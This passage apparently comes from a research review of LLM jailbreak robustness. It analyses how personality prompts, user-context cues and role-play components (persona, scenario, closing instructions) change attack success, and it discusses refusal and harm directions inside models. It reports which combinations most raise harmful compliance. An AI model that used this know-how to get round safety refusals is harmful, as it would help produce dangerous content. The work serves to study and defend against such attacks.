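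The order was stable, but the direction of the effect changed with the wording. The original agreeable prompt lowered success from 14% to 6%. Of its ten paraphrases, seven raised success above 14%, two left it at 14% and only one lowered it. A company that had tested only the original might have adopted it as a safeguard, then lost the benefit when someone edited the wording.

Across the five traits, 46 of the 50 paraphrases were also less safe than the prompts they replaced, with higher success rates. The paper doesn't explain this. GPT-4o may write in a style that happens to weaken this model, in which case the result would also depend on which model wrote the paraphrases.

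### A pattern inside the model

The researchers then looked for signs of these differences in Llama-2-13B's internal activity. They recorded it just before the model began each reply and trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of the activity to predict whether the attack will succeed. Given one successful and one failed attack, the probe scored the successful one higher about 97% of the time. A state's average score also correlated strongly with its success rate (r = 0.94).

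That correlation follows almost automatically from how the researchers trained the probe. They used requests from all six states and trained it to give successful attacks higher scores, so a state with more successes tends to have a higher average score. The correlation is also based on six states at most.

The role prompts are a fairer test because the probe was not trained on them. It still predicted individual outcomes reasonably well, but the correlation between average score and success rate fell to 0.61. The probe may have partly learned features of the personality prompts that have little to do with refusal.

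Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that this activity causes the model to comply. The activity might reflect a result already computed elsewhere in the model, or another feature of the prompt that affects both the activity and compliance. Park and colleagues make no causal claim. To support one, they would have to change the activity directly and see whether the refusals changed.

In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), steering three models away from their usual assistant character made them more likely to take on a new persona. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) applied the same internal push to a model under two personas. Compliance with harmful requests rose from 0% to 95% under an evil persona and reached 45% under the default assistant. The push made the evil persona more evil but had no such effect on the assistant, so the researchers concluded that it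 amplifies whichever persona is active. If they're right, the effect of even a direct change to a model's internal activity depends on context.

### Measuring sensitivity to state

Park and colleagues propose reporting how much a model's robustness varies as well as its usual success rate. Their *State Sensitivity Indicator* is:

SSI(m, a) = 1 − 2 · (standard deviation of ASR(m, a, s) across the states s)

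Success rates in this formula range from 0 to 1, so their standard deviation can't exceed 0.5 and the indicator also lies between 0 and 1. A higher value means a more stable model.

For Llama-2-7B under LAA, the six rates are 2%, 14%, 58%, 16%, 10% and 44%, with a mean of 24%. The squared differences from the mean are 484, 100, 1,156, 64, 196 and 400. Their average is 400, so the standard deviation is 20 points, or 0.20. The indicator is therefore 1 − 2 × 0.20 = 0.60.

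The indicator can show differences that a single test would miss. With no personality prompt, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B look about equally weak against LAA, at 88% and 90%, but their indicators are 0.88 and 0.62.

The indicator alone doesn't show how safe a model is, though. Llama-3.1-8B scores almost as low as Llama-2-7B because every personality made it safer than its 90% baseline, whereas every personality made Llama-2-7B less safe. Vicuna 7B scores a high 0.98 under LAA because the attack succeeds at least 94% of the time in every state. Reporting the highest attack success rate alongside the indicator would give defenders the figure they most need.

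*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) makes a similar argument about attacks. It proposes measuring both how much success varies between versions of an attack and how much the versions cover together. On Mistral 7B, the best of three PAIR templates succeeded 69% of the time, but at least one of the three succeeded 88% of the time. Testing only the best version would therefore understate the danger from someone willing to try several.

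### The kind of request

The result also depends on what the user asks for. Park and colleagues counted how many of the 520 AdvBench requests Llama-2-7B resisted under LAA in every state. It did so for 67% of requests for terrorist content and 60% of those involving child endangerment, but only 12% of those for malicious software. The first two figures come from only 12 and 10 requests, but the difference is large and suggests that a change of state is less dangerous where the model's refusal is strongest.

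*ICON* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies how a request interacts with the conversation an attacker builds around it. The researchers placed ten requests from each of five categories of harm in each of five kinds of context, and tested all 250 combinations on Claude Sonnet 4.5. No single kind of context worked best for every category. The researchers suggest that a model's safeguards weaken when a request fits the conversation around it, because the two often appear together in its training text.

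The finding is plausible, but the experiment supports it less than the published chart implies. Lin and colleagues rescaled the scores within each category so that the best context received 100 and the worst received 0. They describe one of the zeros as complete failure, but the rescaling would produce a zero in every category even if all five contexts had worked well. Chance alone would also probably produce different winners across the categories. If the contexts were equally effective, the same one would have only a 1 in 625 chance of winning all five.

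In a later test on Gemini 3 Pro, matching the context to the request helped the attack, but refining the prompts mostly made up for a context chosen at random. The full attack, which did both, succeeded 92.5% of the time. With a random context, it still succeeded 86.0% of the time, though the answers were less useful to an attacker.

The choice of attack matters for newer models too. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) reports success rates from 0% to 94% across 30 attacks on GPT-5.1. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that the parts of a single role-play attack can change each other's effects.

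### Where general patterns hold

*Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best counter-evidence. It tested 25 personalities in four open models, most of them newer than Park's, using about 380 harmful requests and no separate jailbreak. When system prompts set the personality, largely the same personalities were dangerous across models, with rank correlations between pairs of models ranging from 0.71 to 0.96.

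Some of that agreement is easy to achieve, because the 25 include psychopathy and narcissism. But five of the others correspond to the traits that Park and colleagues used. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered unsafely.

| System prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3.5 9B | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3.3 | 10.7 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| High agreeableness | 2.7 | 7.0 | 10.2 | 10.3 |
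| High conscientiousness | 5.4 | 19.3 | 7.7 | 8.3 |
| High extraversion | 5.6 | 19.3 | 11.5 | 12.0 |
| High openness | 10.5 | 32.8 | 13.0 | 10.8 |
| High neuroticism | 31.3 | 23.0 | 31.8 | 33.8 |

Agreeableness and conscientiousness are near the safe end, and neuroticism is the most or second most dangerous trait for every model. This order resembles the one Park and colleagues found on Llama-2-13B, even though the models, requests and judge were different. The similarity is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can predict a cue's effect in advance.

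The direction of a personality's effect still varies. Compared with the neutral prompt, agreeableness made Llama and Gemma slightly safer but both Qwen models less safe. Both studies tested neuroticism on Llama 3.1 8B. Li and colleagues found that it greatly increased unsafe answers without a jailbreak, while Park and colleagues found that it lowered LAA's success rate from 90% to 72%. The two neurotic prompts were worded differently, so this may not be a true reversal, but an attack could plausibly change a personality's effect.

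Li and colleagues also found that the method of setting a personality affects how often a model gives unsafe answers. On Llama 3.1 8B, a conscientious and agreeable personality led to unsafe answers 3.7% of the time when a system prompt described it, but 81.8% of the time when the researchers steered the model's internal activity towards the same traits. That was the highest rate of any steered personality on this model. On Gemma and the larger Qwen model, all the steered personalities had similar, fairly low rates.

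A harmless addition can also affect one model much more than another. When Li and colleagues added five ordinary example conversations to the personality prompts, Gemma's average rate of unsafe answers fell from 31.6% to 2.8%, but the smaller Qwen model's fell only from 25.2% to 22.5%. According to *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), examples of safe behaviour strengthen protective prompts that give the model a role but weaken those that describe its task.

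Some researchers think the right role can protect almost any model. In *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment*, Zhou, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave models roles such as "mother" and "school principal" and reported improvements across five model families. On a jailbreak benchmark, unsafe answers from DeepSeek-V3 fell from 81.4% to 3.6%. However, the full method also had models in these roles criticise each answer and send it back for revision, a step the researchers describe as crucial. The result is therefore stronger evidence for a system of repeated checks than for the role as a cue.

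The model itself may affect safety more than anything added to it. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested several defences that process the prompt before it reaches the model. Each of the single-turn defences made at least one of six models less safe, but the models' safety ranking hardly changed.

Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, used such regularities to test models with fewer prompts. They compared a new model's replies to a small sample of prompts with those of models they had already tested, assuming that models with similar replies also fail in similar ways. With 50 prompts instead of 2,622, their method identified the most vulnerable quarter of 79 models with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and guessing would score about 0.25. Harmless prompts were about as informative as a typical category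 of harmful ones. They also applied the method to 100 system prompts on one small model.

This makes the view less discouraging for a company with many products to check. But Helm and colleagues predict a model's average vulnerability over a large set of attack prompts, not whether a particular cue will help or hurt against a particular attack. Their method also requires some testing of each new configuration, so a company might avoid testing every combination in full, but it couldn't judge a system prompt just by reading it.

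### From the assistant's personality to the user's

Park and colleagues induced all of their states with system prompts about the assistant. Telling a model that it is anxious instructs it how to behave, while telling it that its *user* is anxious gives it a fact that it may or may not act on. Information about the user might have a smaller effect, or the opposite effect if the model responds to the user's anxiety with more care. Park and colleagues list personalisation and long conversations as states to study later, so their numbers can't be applied directly to user context signals.

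The closest evidence about users also suggests that the result depends on the combination, but it is less controlled. Under Yildirim's jailbreak, user context moved the harm scores of Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro in opposite directions, and DeepSeek 3.2 reacted in opposite ways in the studies by Yildirim and by Guo and colleagues. These models are larger and more recent than Park's, so dependence on the combination is probably not limited to small, old models. But neither study compared several jailbreaks, so they can't show whether the effect of a user cue changes direction from one jailbreak to another.

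## Are the reported interactions real or products of scale and noise?

In DeepSeek 3.2, the biography and disclosure lowered the harm score by 9.7 points without a jailbreak and by 1.6 points with one. They seem to have lost most of their protective effect under attack, but the difference could be due to chance or to measuring the effect in percentage points. The published numbers are detailed enough for a rough check of both possibilities.

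### The missing test

Yildirim tested the cue's effect on harmful tasks and its effect under the jailbreak, but not whether the two effects differ. In Opus 4.5, the cue lowered harm by 1.1 points without the jailbreak and by 2.8 points with it. The difference is 1.7 points, with a margin of error of about 3.3, so these results do not establish that the jailbreak strengthened the cue's effect, even though only the second reduction was significant.

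This mistake is common. *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience* (Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers, 2011) reviewed 513 articles and found 157 in which researchers might have been tempted to make it. They tested the difference directly in 78 of these and compared significance levels at least once in the other 79.

The table gives the interaction contrasts in percentage points, calculated here from Yildirim's published figures because the paper does not report them. A positive contrast for harm scores, or a negative one for refusals, means weaker protection under attack.

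| Model | Harm effect, no jailbreak | Harm effect, jailbreak | Harm contrast | Refusal contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.2 | −9.7 | −1.6 | +8.1 ± 5.6 | −14.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −1.7 | +4.9 | +6.6 ± 6.2 | +7.9 |
| GPT 5-mini | −0.9 | −0.2 | +0.7 ± 4.9 | −8.5 |
| Haiku 4.5 | −3.8 | −4.3 | −0.5 ± 3.9 | +1.7 |
| Opus 4.5 | −1.1 | −2.8 | −1.7 ± 3.3 | +4.6 |
| GPT 5.2 | −1.4 | −4.0 | −2.6 ± 5.0 | −10.8 |
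| Sonnet 4.5 | −4.0 | −8.4 | −4.4 ± 4.8 | +7.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −6.6 | −12.1 | −5.5 ± 6.9 | +6.2 |

The margins are approximate 95% intervals that treat the two effects as independent. For DeepSeek, the published intervals extend about 4.7 and 3.0 points to either side, so the combined margin is √(4.7² + 3.0²), or about 5.6 points.

Protection against harm held or grew under the jailbreak in five of the eight models by point estimate, and the average contrast is only 0.1 points, so the data don't support a general claim that this jailbreak weakens the cue. The intervals for DeepSeek's and Gemini 3 Pro's contrasts both exclude zero, but after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction for eight tests their p-values are about 0.04 and 0.15, so only DeepSeek's remains significant.

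The contrasts also differ between models by more than chance would usually produce (p ≈ 0.005 in a standard heterogeneity test). This suggests that the result depends on the combination, but the test assumes that errors in different models are independent, which may not hold because all eight models faced the same tasks.

The jailbreak changed the cue's effects on harm scores and refusals in opposite directions for two models. In GPT 5.2, the cue raised refusals by 10.2 points without the jailbreak and not at all with it, yet its effect on harm seemed to grow. Gemini 3 Pro showed the reverse. Someone who looked only at refusals would conclude that the jailbreak overrides the cue in GPT 5.2, but the harm scores don't support that conclusion.

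DeepSeek's contrast is also weak evidence about mental health. Of its 8.1 points, 4.7 (± 5.2) come from the generic biography and 3.4 (± 4.2) from the disclosure sentence. The interaction is clear only when the two are combined.

### Why the individual tasks matter

The margins above are approximate because the same tasks appear in every condition. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues point out that ordinary error bars can't show whether repeated measurements differ, because the bars don't reflect how strongly the measurements are correlated.

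We can also calculate DeepSeek's contrast from the jailbreak's effect, which was 54.5 points with the cue and 46.4 without it. The difference is again 8.1 points, but treating the two effects as independent raises the margin of error from 5.6 to 9.8 points, so the interval includes zero.

The wider margin is almost certainly too wide. A task that DeepSeek completes only when jailbroken will probably show a large jailbreak effect both with and without the cue, so the two effects are far from independent. The narrower margin could also be wrong. The true margin is below 5.6 if the cue protects the same tasks with and without the jailbreak, but it could be as high as 7.7 if the cue tends to protect different tasks. At 7.7, the interval for DeepSeek's contrast would still exclude zero, but the contrast would no longer be significant after the correction.

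The results for the other models are less certain. Gemini 3 Pro's interval would include zero if the two cue effects had a slight negative correlation, and Sonnet 4.5's would exclude zero if they had a positive correlation of about 0.2.

A proper test would calculate the contrast separately for each task i:

dᵢ = (jailbreak with cue − jailbreak without cue)ᵢ − (harmful with cue − harmful without cue)ᵢ

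Applying Yildirim's permutation test to the 176 values of dᵢ would then show whether the average contrast could be due to chance, and would require no new runs.

### How many tasks an interaction needs

An interaction is harder to detect than the effect it modifies. Suppose that an attack removes a fraction f of a cue's effect. The contrast is then only f times as large as the original effect. It also has about twice the variance, because it is the difference between two effects. To have the same chance of detecting it, a study needs more tasks in each condition by a factor of:

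2 / f²

If the attack removes the whole effect, the study needs twice as many tasks to detect that change as it would to detect the original effect. It needs about four times as many if the attack removes 70% of the effect, and eight times as many if it removes half. The statistics blog Data Colada gives the same figure for a 70% reduction. It also reports that if a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect, a follow-up with the same sample size per condition has a 51% chance of detecting that the effect has been eliminated.

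*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) gets its larger number by comparing an interaction with a main effect, which averages over all the conditions and so uses all the data. The interaction has twice the standard error, and if it is also half as large, the study needs 4², or 16, times the sample.

By the same approximations, 176 tasks gave Yildirim about a 93% chance of detecting a complete loss of the cue's effect in DeepSeek. The chance was below 50% in each of the other seven models because the cue's effect was small even without the jailbreak. Most of the intervals that include zero are therefore weak evidence about whether the jailbreak changed the cue's effect.

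It is easier to test whether the cue still has any effect under the jailbreak, because that requires only one comparison, between harm scores with and without the cue. Gemini 3 Flash and the three Claude models all had significantly lower scores with the cue, so this jailbreak did not erase the cue's effect in those four models.

Better planning can recover some of the lost power. *How many participants do I need to test an interaction?* (Sommet, Weissman and colleagues, 2022) reports simulations in which a mixed design, where the same participants take part in more than one condition, increased power by 75%. Committing in advance to a contrast that tests for complete loss increased it by 63%. Yildirim already ran every task in every condition, so a task-by-task analysis could benefit from the repetition.

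### Changing the scale

Even a precisely measured interaction can look different on another scale. The next table converts three models' harm scores to log-odds. The conversion is only illustrative, because a harm score is an average of partial grades, not a probability.

| Model | Cue's effect, no jailbreak | Cue's effect, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.2 | −0.43 | −0.12 |
| GPT 5.2 | −0.16 | −0.24 |
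| Sonnet 4.5 | −0.39 | −1.12 |

The cue's effect on DeepSeek still looks weaker under the jailbreak, but the evidence is borderline. Scaling the published intervals proportionally gives a contrast of about 0.31 ± 0.31, which chance could just about produce. For Sonnet, the contrast's interval included zero in percentage points, but in log-odds the cue's effect is stronger under the jailbreak by about 0.73 ± 0.58. The log-odds approximation is poor for scores as low as Sonnet's, but Sonnet's refusal rates, which are true proportions, show the same pattern. The cue raised their log-odds by about 0.22 without the jailbreak and 1.25 with it.

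The choice of scale therefore affects which view looks better supported. When effects are measured in log-odds, the best evidence that the jailbreak overrides the cue is weaker, and the evidence that it can do the opposite is stronger.

GPT 5.2's results fit the additive view fairly well, if the cue has a fixed effect on a hidden scale. Under the jailbreak, the cue's effect nearly tripled from 1.4 to 4.0 percentage points. In log-odds it grew by less than half, and the margins of error are wide enough that it may not have grown at all on that scale.

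### Interactions that no scale can remove

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, explained which interactions depend on the scale. Psychologists had measured how often people remembered something and drawn conclusions about the memory itself, without knowing how the scores related to it. If a higher score always means more of the hidden quantity, but nobody knows how much more, some interactions in the scores could disappear on the hidden scale.

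These are *removable interactions*. In a two-by-two experiment, an interaction is removable if neither factor's effect changes direction depending on the other. If either effect does change direction, the result is a *crossover interaction*, which survives any rescaling that preserves the order of the results. We therefore have to check both whether the attack reverses the cue's effect and whether the cue reverses the attack's effect.

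Loftus showed that if we don't know the exact form of the curve linking the hidden quantity to the score, only crossover interactions support a conclusion about the hidden quantity. Knowing that the curve is S-shaped isn't enough. The additive view goes further by specifying log-odds as the hidden scale.

A change of scale could remove DeepSeek's interaction, because the cue lowered the harm score with and without the jailbreak, and the jailbreak raised it with and without the cue. The interaction would disappear on a scale where the gap between 83.7% and 85.3% was as wide as the gap between 29.2% and 38.9%. On the log-odds scale, the first gap is relatively wider than it is in percentage points, but still only about a quarter as wide as the second.

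An interaction can be real even if a change of scale would remove it. Removing Sonnet's interaction would require a scale on which the gap between 13.1% and 13.7% is as wide as the gap between 4.7% and 9.7%. Such a scale exists mathematically, but there is no reason to believe that it reflects how a model works.

DeepSeek's refusal rates were all zero under the jailbreak, which makes them an intermediate case. If the cue's effect under attack were exactly zero, no rescaling could remove the interaction. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, call this type of interaction "borderline nonremovable" and warn against relying on it when one condition is at a floor or ceiling.

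They also found that only four of the 66 significant two-by-two interactions in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging* were clear crossovers, the type that no rescaling can remove.

Three of Yildirim's models show a crossover in their average harm scores. In Gemini 3 Pro, the cue lowered harm by 1.7 points without the jailbreak and raised it by 4.9 with it. In Gemini 3 Flash, the jailbreak raised harm by 4.1 points without the cue and lowered it by 1.3 with it. Opus 4.5 showed a smaller version of the same reversal. None of the three has good evidence for both directions, which a convincing crossover needs. Gemini 3 Pro comes closest, with a significant increase of 4.9 points, but its decrease of 1.7 could easily be chance.

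### Crossovers between personalities and attacks

Park and colleagues provide better candidates. Their results can show whether the ranking of personalities changes between models, or whether the ranking of attacks changes between personalities. No request succeeded without an attack in any state, so we can't tell from these results whether adding an attack reverses a personality's effect.

Under the LAA attack, Llama-2-7B complied with 58% of requests when given the conscientious personality prompt and 14% when given the open one. The order reversed for Llama-2-13B, which complied with 14% and 38%, respectively. The published totals don't show which of the 50 requests succeeded under both prompts, but even with the least favourable overlap, each difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p is below 0.001 for the 7B model and about 0.03 for the 13B model).

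Further tests gave results in the same direction. On 520 requests, the smaller model's rates were 53.8% and 10.6%. The larger model was again more vulnerable with the open prompt on two other benchmarks, at 50% against 18% on MaliciousInstruct and 14% against 5% on JailbreakBench. The smaller model never complied on either benchmark, so neither can be used to test its half of the reversal.

This is a real crossover, so no single ranking of personalities holds for every model. The crossover is consistent with the additive view, which lets each model have its own response to a cue.

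A second crossover, within a single model, is harder to explain on the additive view. With no personality prompt, AutoDAN succeeded against Llama-2-7B on 16% of requests and LAA on 2%. With the conscientious prompt, LAA succeeded on 58% and AutoDAN still on 16%. If each prompt and each attack added a fixed amount to the log-odds of success on every request, the attack that worked better under one condition would work better under both.

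The first half of this reversal is based on eight successes against one (p is at most about 0.04), and it stands out partly because there were many pairs to choose from. It may also depend on the main experiment's deterministic setting, since LAA's rate with no prompt rose to 20% when Park and colleagues allowed random sampling.

Llama-3.1-8B shows a similar pattern. AutoDAN succeeded on 2% of requests with the agreeable prompt and 36% with the extraverted one. Under LAA the order reversed, with success rates of 52% for the agreeable prompt and 38% for the extraverted one. The difference under LAA is only seven requests, but the agreeable prompt also had the higher LAA success rate on the other two benchmarks, at 84% against 69% and 69% against 60%.

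These results count against the simplest additive model, in which a prompt has the same effect on every request. An additive model can still produce reversals in the averages if the effects vary between requests. To rule that out, researchers would need a request on which AutoDAN is more likely to succeed with no prompt and LAA is more likely to succeed with the conscientious prompt. The totals don't show whether any such request exists.

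### Errors by the judge

An automatic judge can hide an interaction or create one. Park and colleagues compared their GPT-4 judge with three human experts on 100 answers. It wrongly marked 4.8% of the safe answers as jailbroken and missed 13.2% of the jailbroken ones. If those error rates held in every condition, the measured success rate would be:

measured rate = 0.048 + 0.82 × true rate

Every difference and interaction contrast in percentage points would shrink to 82% of its true size. Errors of this kind can't create an interaction in percentage points, though they can create one in log-odds. They are also far too small to explain LAA's jump from 2% to 58%.

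The simpler judge, which looks for refusal phrases, wrongly marked 53.2% of safe answers as jailbroken. At that rate, a measured difference would be about a third of the true one. The results on MaliciousInstruct and JailbreakBench come from this judge, so their percentages are less reliable than the direction of the differences.

But error rates probably vary between conditions. The GPT-4 judge found that Llama-3-8B never complied under AutoDAN in any of the six states. A 4.8% error rate on those 300 answers would have produced about 14 false successes, so the judge must make fewer mistakes on plain refusals than on the answers in the validation sample.

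Variation like this could make a jailbreak appear to override a cue when it doesn't. Yildirim warns that the GPT-4o judge may be sensitive to hedging, and the jailbreak in that study forbids much of the usual hedging and refusal language. If the cue makes a model hedge more without changing what it does, and the judge scores hedged answers as less harmful, the cue would seem protective without the jailbreak, and its effect would seem to disappear once the jailbreak suppressed the hedging. To check for this, human graders could score a sample of answers from all four conditions without knowing which condition each came from.

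### Attacks that don't work

Yildirim's jailbreak reliably raised harm scores only in DeepSeek 3.2 and GPT 5.2, so the other six contrasts can't show whether the cue still has an effect under a jailbreak that works. Sonnet 4.5's contrast, for example, may mean only that the model becomes more cautious when a biography precedes an obvious manipulation attempt.

The attack worked on two models, GPT 5.2 and DeepSeek. The GPT 5.2 result is inconclusive because the cue's effect without the jailbreak was only 1.4 points, and the contrast of −2.6 ± 5.0 is compatible with either a complete loss of that effect or a large increase in it. That leaves DeepSeek, whose refusals were at the floor.

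Selecting the models in which an attack worked can also bias the result if researchers measure the cue's effect in the same runs. If the jailbroken score without the cue is too high by chance, the attack looks more effective and the cue more protective than they are. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the attack for each model in one set of runs and measuring the cue's effect in another.

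## Does the model still register harm when a persona attack succeeds?

Refusal rates can't show whether a model still registers harm when a jailbreak succeeds. DeepSeek 3.2 refused nothing under Yildirim's jailbreak. The jailbreak may have stopped the model from distinguishing harmful tasks from harmless ones, or the model may still have distinguished them without this affecting its answers.

Whether the model still registers harm affects what a protective cue can do. If an attack erases the internal signal that a request is harmful, a cue has nothing to strengthen. If the attack only stops that signal from affecting the answer, a cue could strengthen the signal without visibly changing the answer, although a monitor that reads the signal directly might still catch the request. Researchers can investigate this in open models, where they can record and edit internal activity.

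### Harm and refusal as separate signals

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) averaged a model's internal activity over harmful instructions and over harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other to get the *refusal direction*. The models had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but removing this direction at every layer and every position in the text effectively disabled refusal on them. Adding it made the models refuse harmless instructions.

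The experiment showed that this direction controls refusal, but researchers often assumed that it measured harmfulness too. The two are easy to confuse because a model normally refuses the requests it recognises as harmful, so they differ only when the model makes a mistake.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated a model's representation of harmfulness from its representation of refusal by studying harmful instructions it had accepted and harmless ones it had refused. At the last token of the instruction, the model's activity mostly reflected whether the instruction was harmful, even if the model went on to accept it. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting that ends the user's turn, the activity mostly reflected whether the model would refuse.

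Pushing a model's activity along either the harm direction or the refusal direction made it refuse harmless instructions, so Zhao and colleagues needed another test to distinguish the two. After each harmless instruction, they asked the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the instruction could cause harm. Pushing along the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction usually left it at "No".

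Jailbreaks generally lowered the refusal signal, but some types left the harm signal high. Zhao and colleagues used the harm signal to build a detector, Latent Guard, and tested it on successful jailbreaks. It was right on 75% of persuasion attacks against Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate filter model. In most of those cases, Qwen2 complied even though its internal activity still marked the request as harmful.

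### Attacks that weaken the harm signal

Other evidence suggests that jailbreaks can weaken a model's internal signal that a request is harmful. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) found that successful jailbreaks significantly lowered this harm signal at the end of the instruction in most of the models tested. The drop was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B. But the jailbreaks that lowered the signal most, such as those written as poems, were not the most successful, so a weaker harm signal can't fully explain why jailbreaks work.

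Their harm signal may also have partly reflected refusal. They checked it by adding it to a model's activations and confirming that the model then refused harmless questions, but Zhao and colleagues later showed that adding the refusal direction has the same effect.

Whether the model still registers harm seems to depend on the type of attack. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared three attacks in *HARC*. DAN, a well-known persona attack, lowered the refusal signal in the prompt and left the harm signal intact. CodeAttack lowered both. PAIR, in which a second model rewrites the request, pushed the harm signal below zero but raised the refusal signal, and still succeeded. Under DAN and PAIR, both signals returned strongly while the model was writing its answer, which Chua and colleagues think is too late to change what it does.

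The DAN result therefore fits the idea that a persona attack breaks the link between registering harm and behaviour, but DAN is only one prompt. Park and colleagues' probe can't settle the question because it measured activity just before the reply, where Zhao and colleagues found that activity mostly reflects refusal rather than harm.

### Following the signal through a role-play prompt

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li studied persona attacks in much more detail. They took 920 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench and wrote a benign counterpart for each, with the same topic, grammatical form and requested output but no harmful goal. They then placed both versions in four role-play prompts, set in academic threat analysis, military intelligence, a security exercise and historical research. Because the requests are matched, any difference in the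 model's activity between the two versions should come mainly from the harm and not from the topic or the role play.

Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the plain harmful requests, depending on the model and benchmark. When the requests were placed inside the role-play prompts, the average refusal rate fell to between 0% and 10.4%.

To follow the harm signal, they subtracted the average activity for benign requests from the average for harmful ones. Let r be this difference for plain requests and δ the same difference inside a role-play prompt. The signal that remains is:

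remaining signal = (δ · r) / (r · r)

A score of 1 means the role-play prompt left the difference as strong as before in its original direction, and 0 means none of the difference remained in that direction. The researchers calculated the score over the words of the request, and again over the formatting tokens that open the model's answer. The table shows the AdvBench results, averaged over the four prompts and the last quarter of each model's layers.

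| Model | Refusal, plain | Refusal, role play | Signal at request, attack worked | Signal at answer start, attack worked | Signal at answer start, model still refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.9% | 5.9% | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.7% | 4.2% | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96.5% | 5.7% | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3 14B | 99.4% | 0.0% | 0.76 | 0.07 | – |

When the attack worked, most of the signal remained at the request but little remained at the start of the answer. In Llama, the difference at the answer start shrank to 29% of its original size and changed direction (cosine similarity of 0.47 with the original). Multiplying the two gives about 0.13, close to the score in the table. Scores on HarmBench were similar, at 0.79 to 0.85 at the request and 0.17 to 0.25 at the answer start in the three models that sometimes still refused.

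"Attack worked" here means only that the model stopped refusing, so it includes some cases where the answer gave no real help. For Qwen3, counting only the harmful answers barely changed the scores.

### How much the signal explains

The contrast between the two positions is partly expected. These models process text in order, so the closing instructions of a role-play prompt, which come after the request, can't change the signal at the request. The persona and the opening of the scenario come before the request and could have weakened that signal, so the scores of 0.75 to 0.80 do give some information about their effect.

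The low scores at the start of the answer are partly a result of compliance. With plain requests, a model is about to refuse the harmful version and answer the benign one, so its activity should differ sharply between the two. Once the role play makes it answer both, much of that difference should disappear, whatever the cause.

Requests that the models still refused scored 0.26 to 0.30 at the answer start, compared with about 0.1 when the attack worked. Since 0.26 to 0.30 is already far below 1, most of the loss occurred even when the model refused, and only the further drop accompanied compliance. The groups were very uneven in size. In Llama, for example, the academic prompt overturned 453 refusals and left four. But the gap persisted when the researchers excluded small groups and measured every request against the same reference.

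The refusal rates could also differ because, in every model except Gemma, the plain prompts included a one-line system message that the role-play prompts lacked. Gemma had no system message in either condition and showed the same pattern, so the missing message probably isn't the explanation.

Gemma's starting refusal rate of 52.7% is doubtful because it comes from a program that looks for refusal phrases. In a later experiment on about half of the same requests, a language-model judge classified 98.8% of Gemma's responses as refusals. The role play may therefore have lowered refusals by more than the first figures show.

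### Which part of the role play matters

The researchers also split each prompt into a persona, a scenario around the request, and closing instructions about the task and format. They tested all eight combinations of these parts on 457 requests, this time keeping the system message the same. A judge counted an answer as harmful compliance only if it gave concrete help towards a harmful goal.

The table gives averages for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5, the three models in the original version of this experiment. The last column gives harmful compliance in log-odds.

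| Parts of the prompt | Refusal | Harmful compliance | Log-odds of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | 78.0% | 13.9% | −1.82 |
| Persona | 73.3% | 17.7% | −1.54 |
| Scenario | 64.0% | 19.3% | −1.43 |
| Instructions | 64.6% | 26.4% | −1.03 |
| Persona and scenario | 23.6% | 50.5% | +0.02 |
| Persona and instructions | 40.3% | 50.9% | +0.04 |
| Scenario and instructions | 23.7% | 65.8% | +0.65 |
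| All three | 4.4% | 80.2% | +1.40 |

The persona alone raised harmful compliance by only 3.8 points. No single part of the attack raised compliance much, but any two together brought it to at least half. Much of the effect attributed to personas may therefore come from the surrounding scenario and instructions.

With Qwen3 included, adding the scenario to the closing instructions raised harmful compliance by 38.4 points, and adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7. Adding the persona to both raised it by another 12.4 points.

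Without a persona, the scenario and instructions had an interaction contrast of +35.0 percentage points, so each had a much larger effect when the other was present. In the table, this interaction also holds on the log-odds scale, where the scenario adds 0.39 by itself and 1.68 when the instructions are present.

With a persona, the four-model contrast was −9.2 points. In log-odds, the three-model figures are nearly additive, since the scenario adds 1.56 without the instructions and 1.36 with them. The persona seems to partly substitute for the boost that the scenario and instructions otherwise give each other.

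These interactions depend on the judge, which marked 9,302 of the 58,496 answers as uncertain. If the uncertain and unclassified answers all turned out in the least favourable way, either interaction could change sign, as could the effect of adding the persona. This is unlikely, and even then, adding the scenario to the instructions would still raise harmful compliance by 9.9 points, and adding the instructions to the scenario would raise it by 17.9 points.

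In the table, combining the persona with the scenario led to almost the same refusal rate as combining the scenario with the instructions, but harmful compliance differed by 15 points. Refusal rates alone would not show this difference.

### Restoring refusal from the inside

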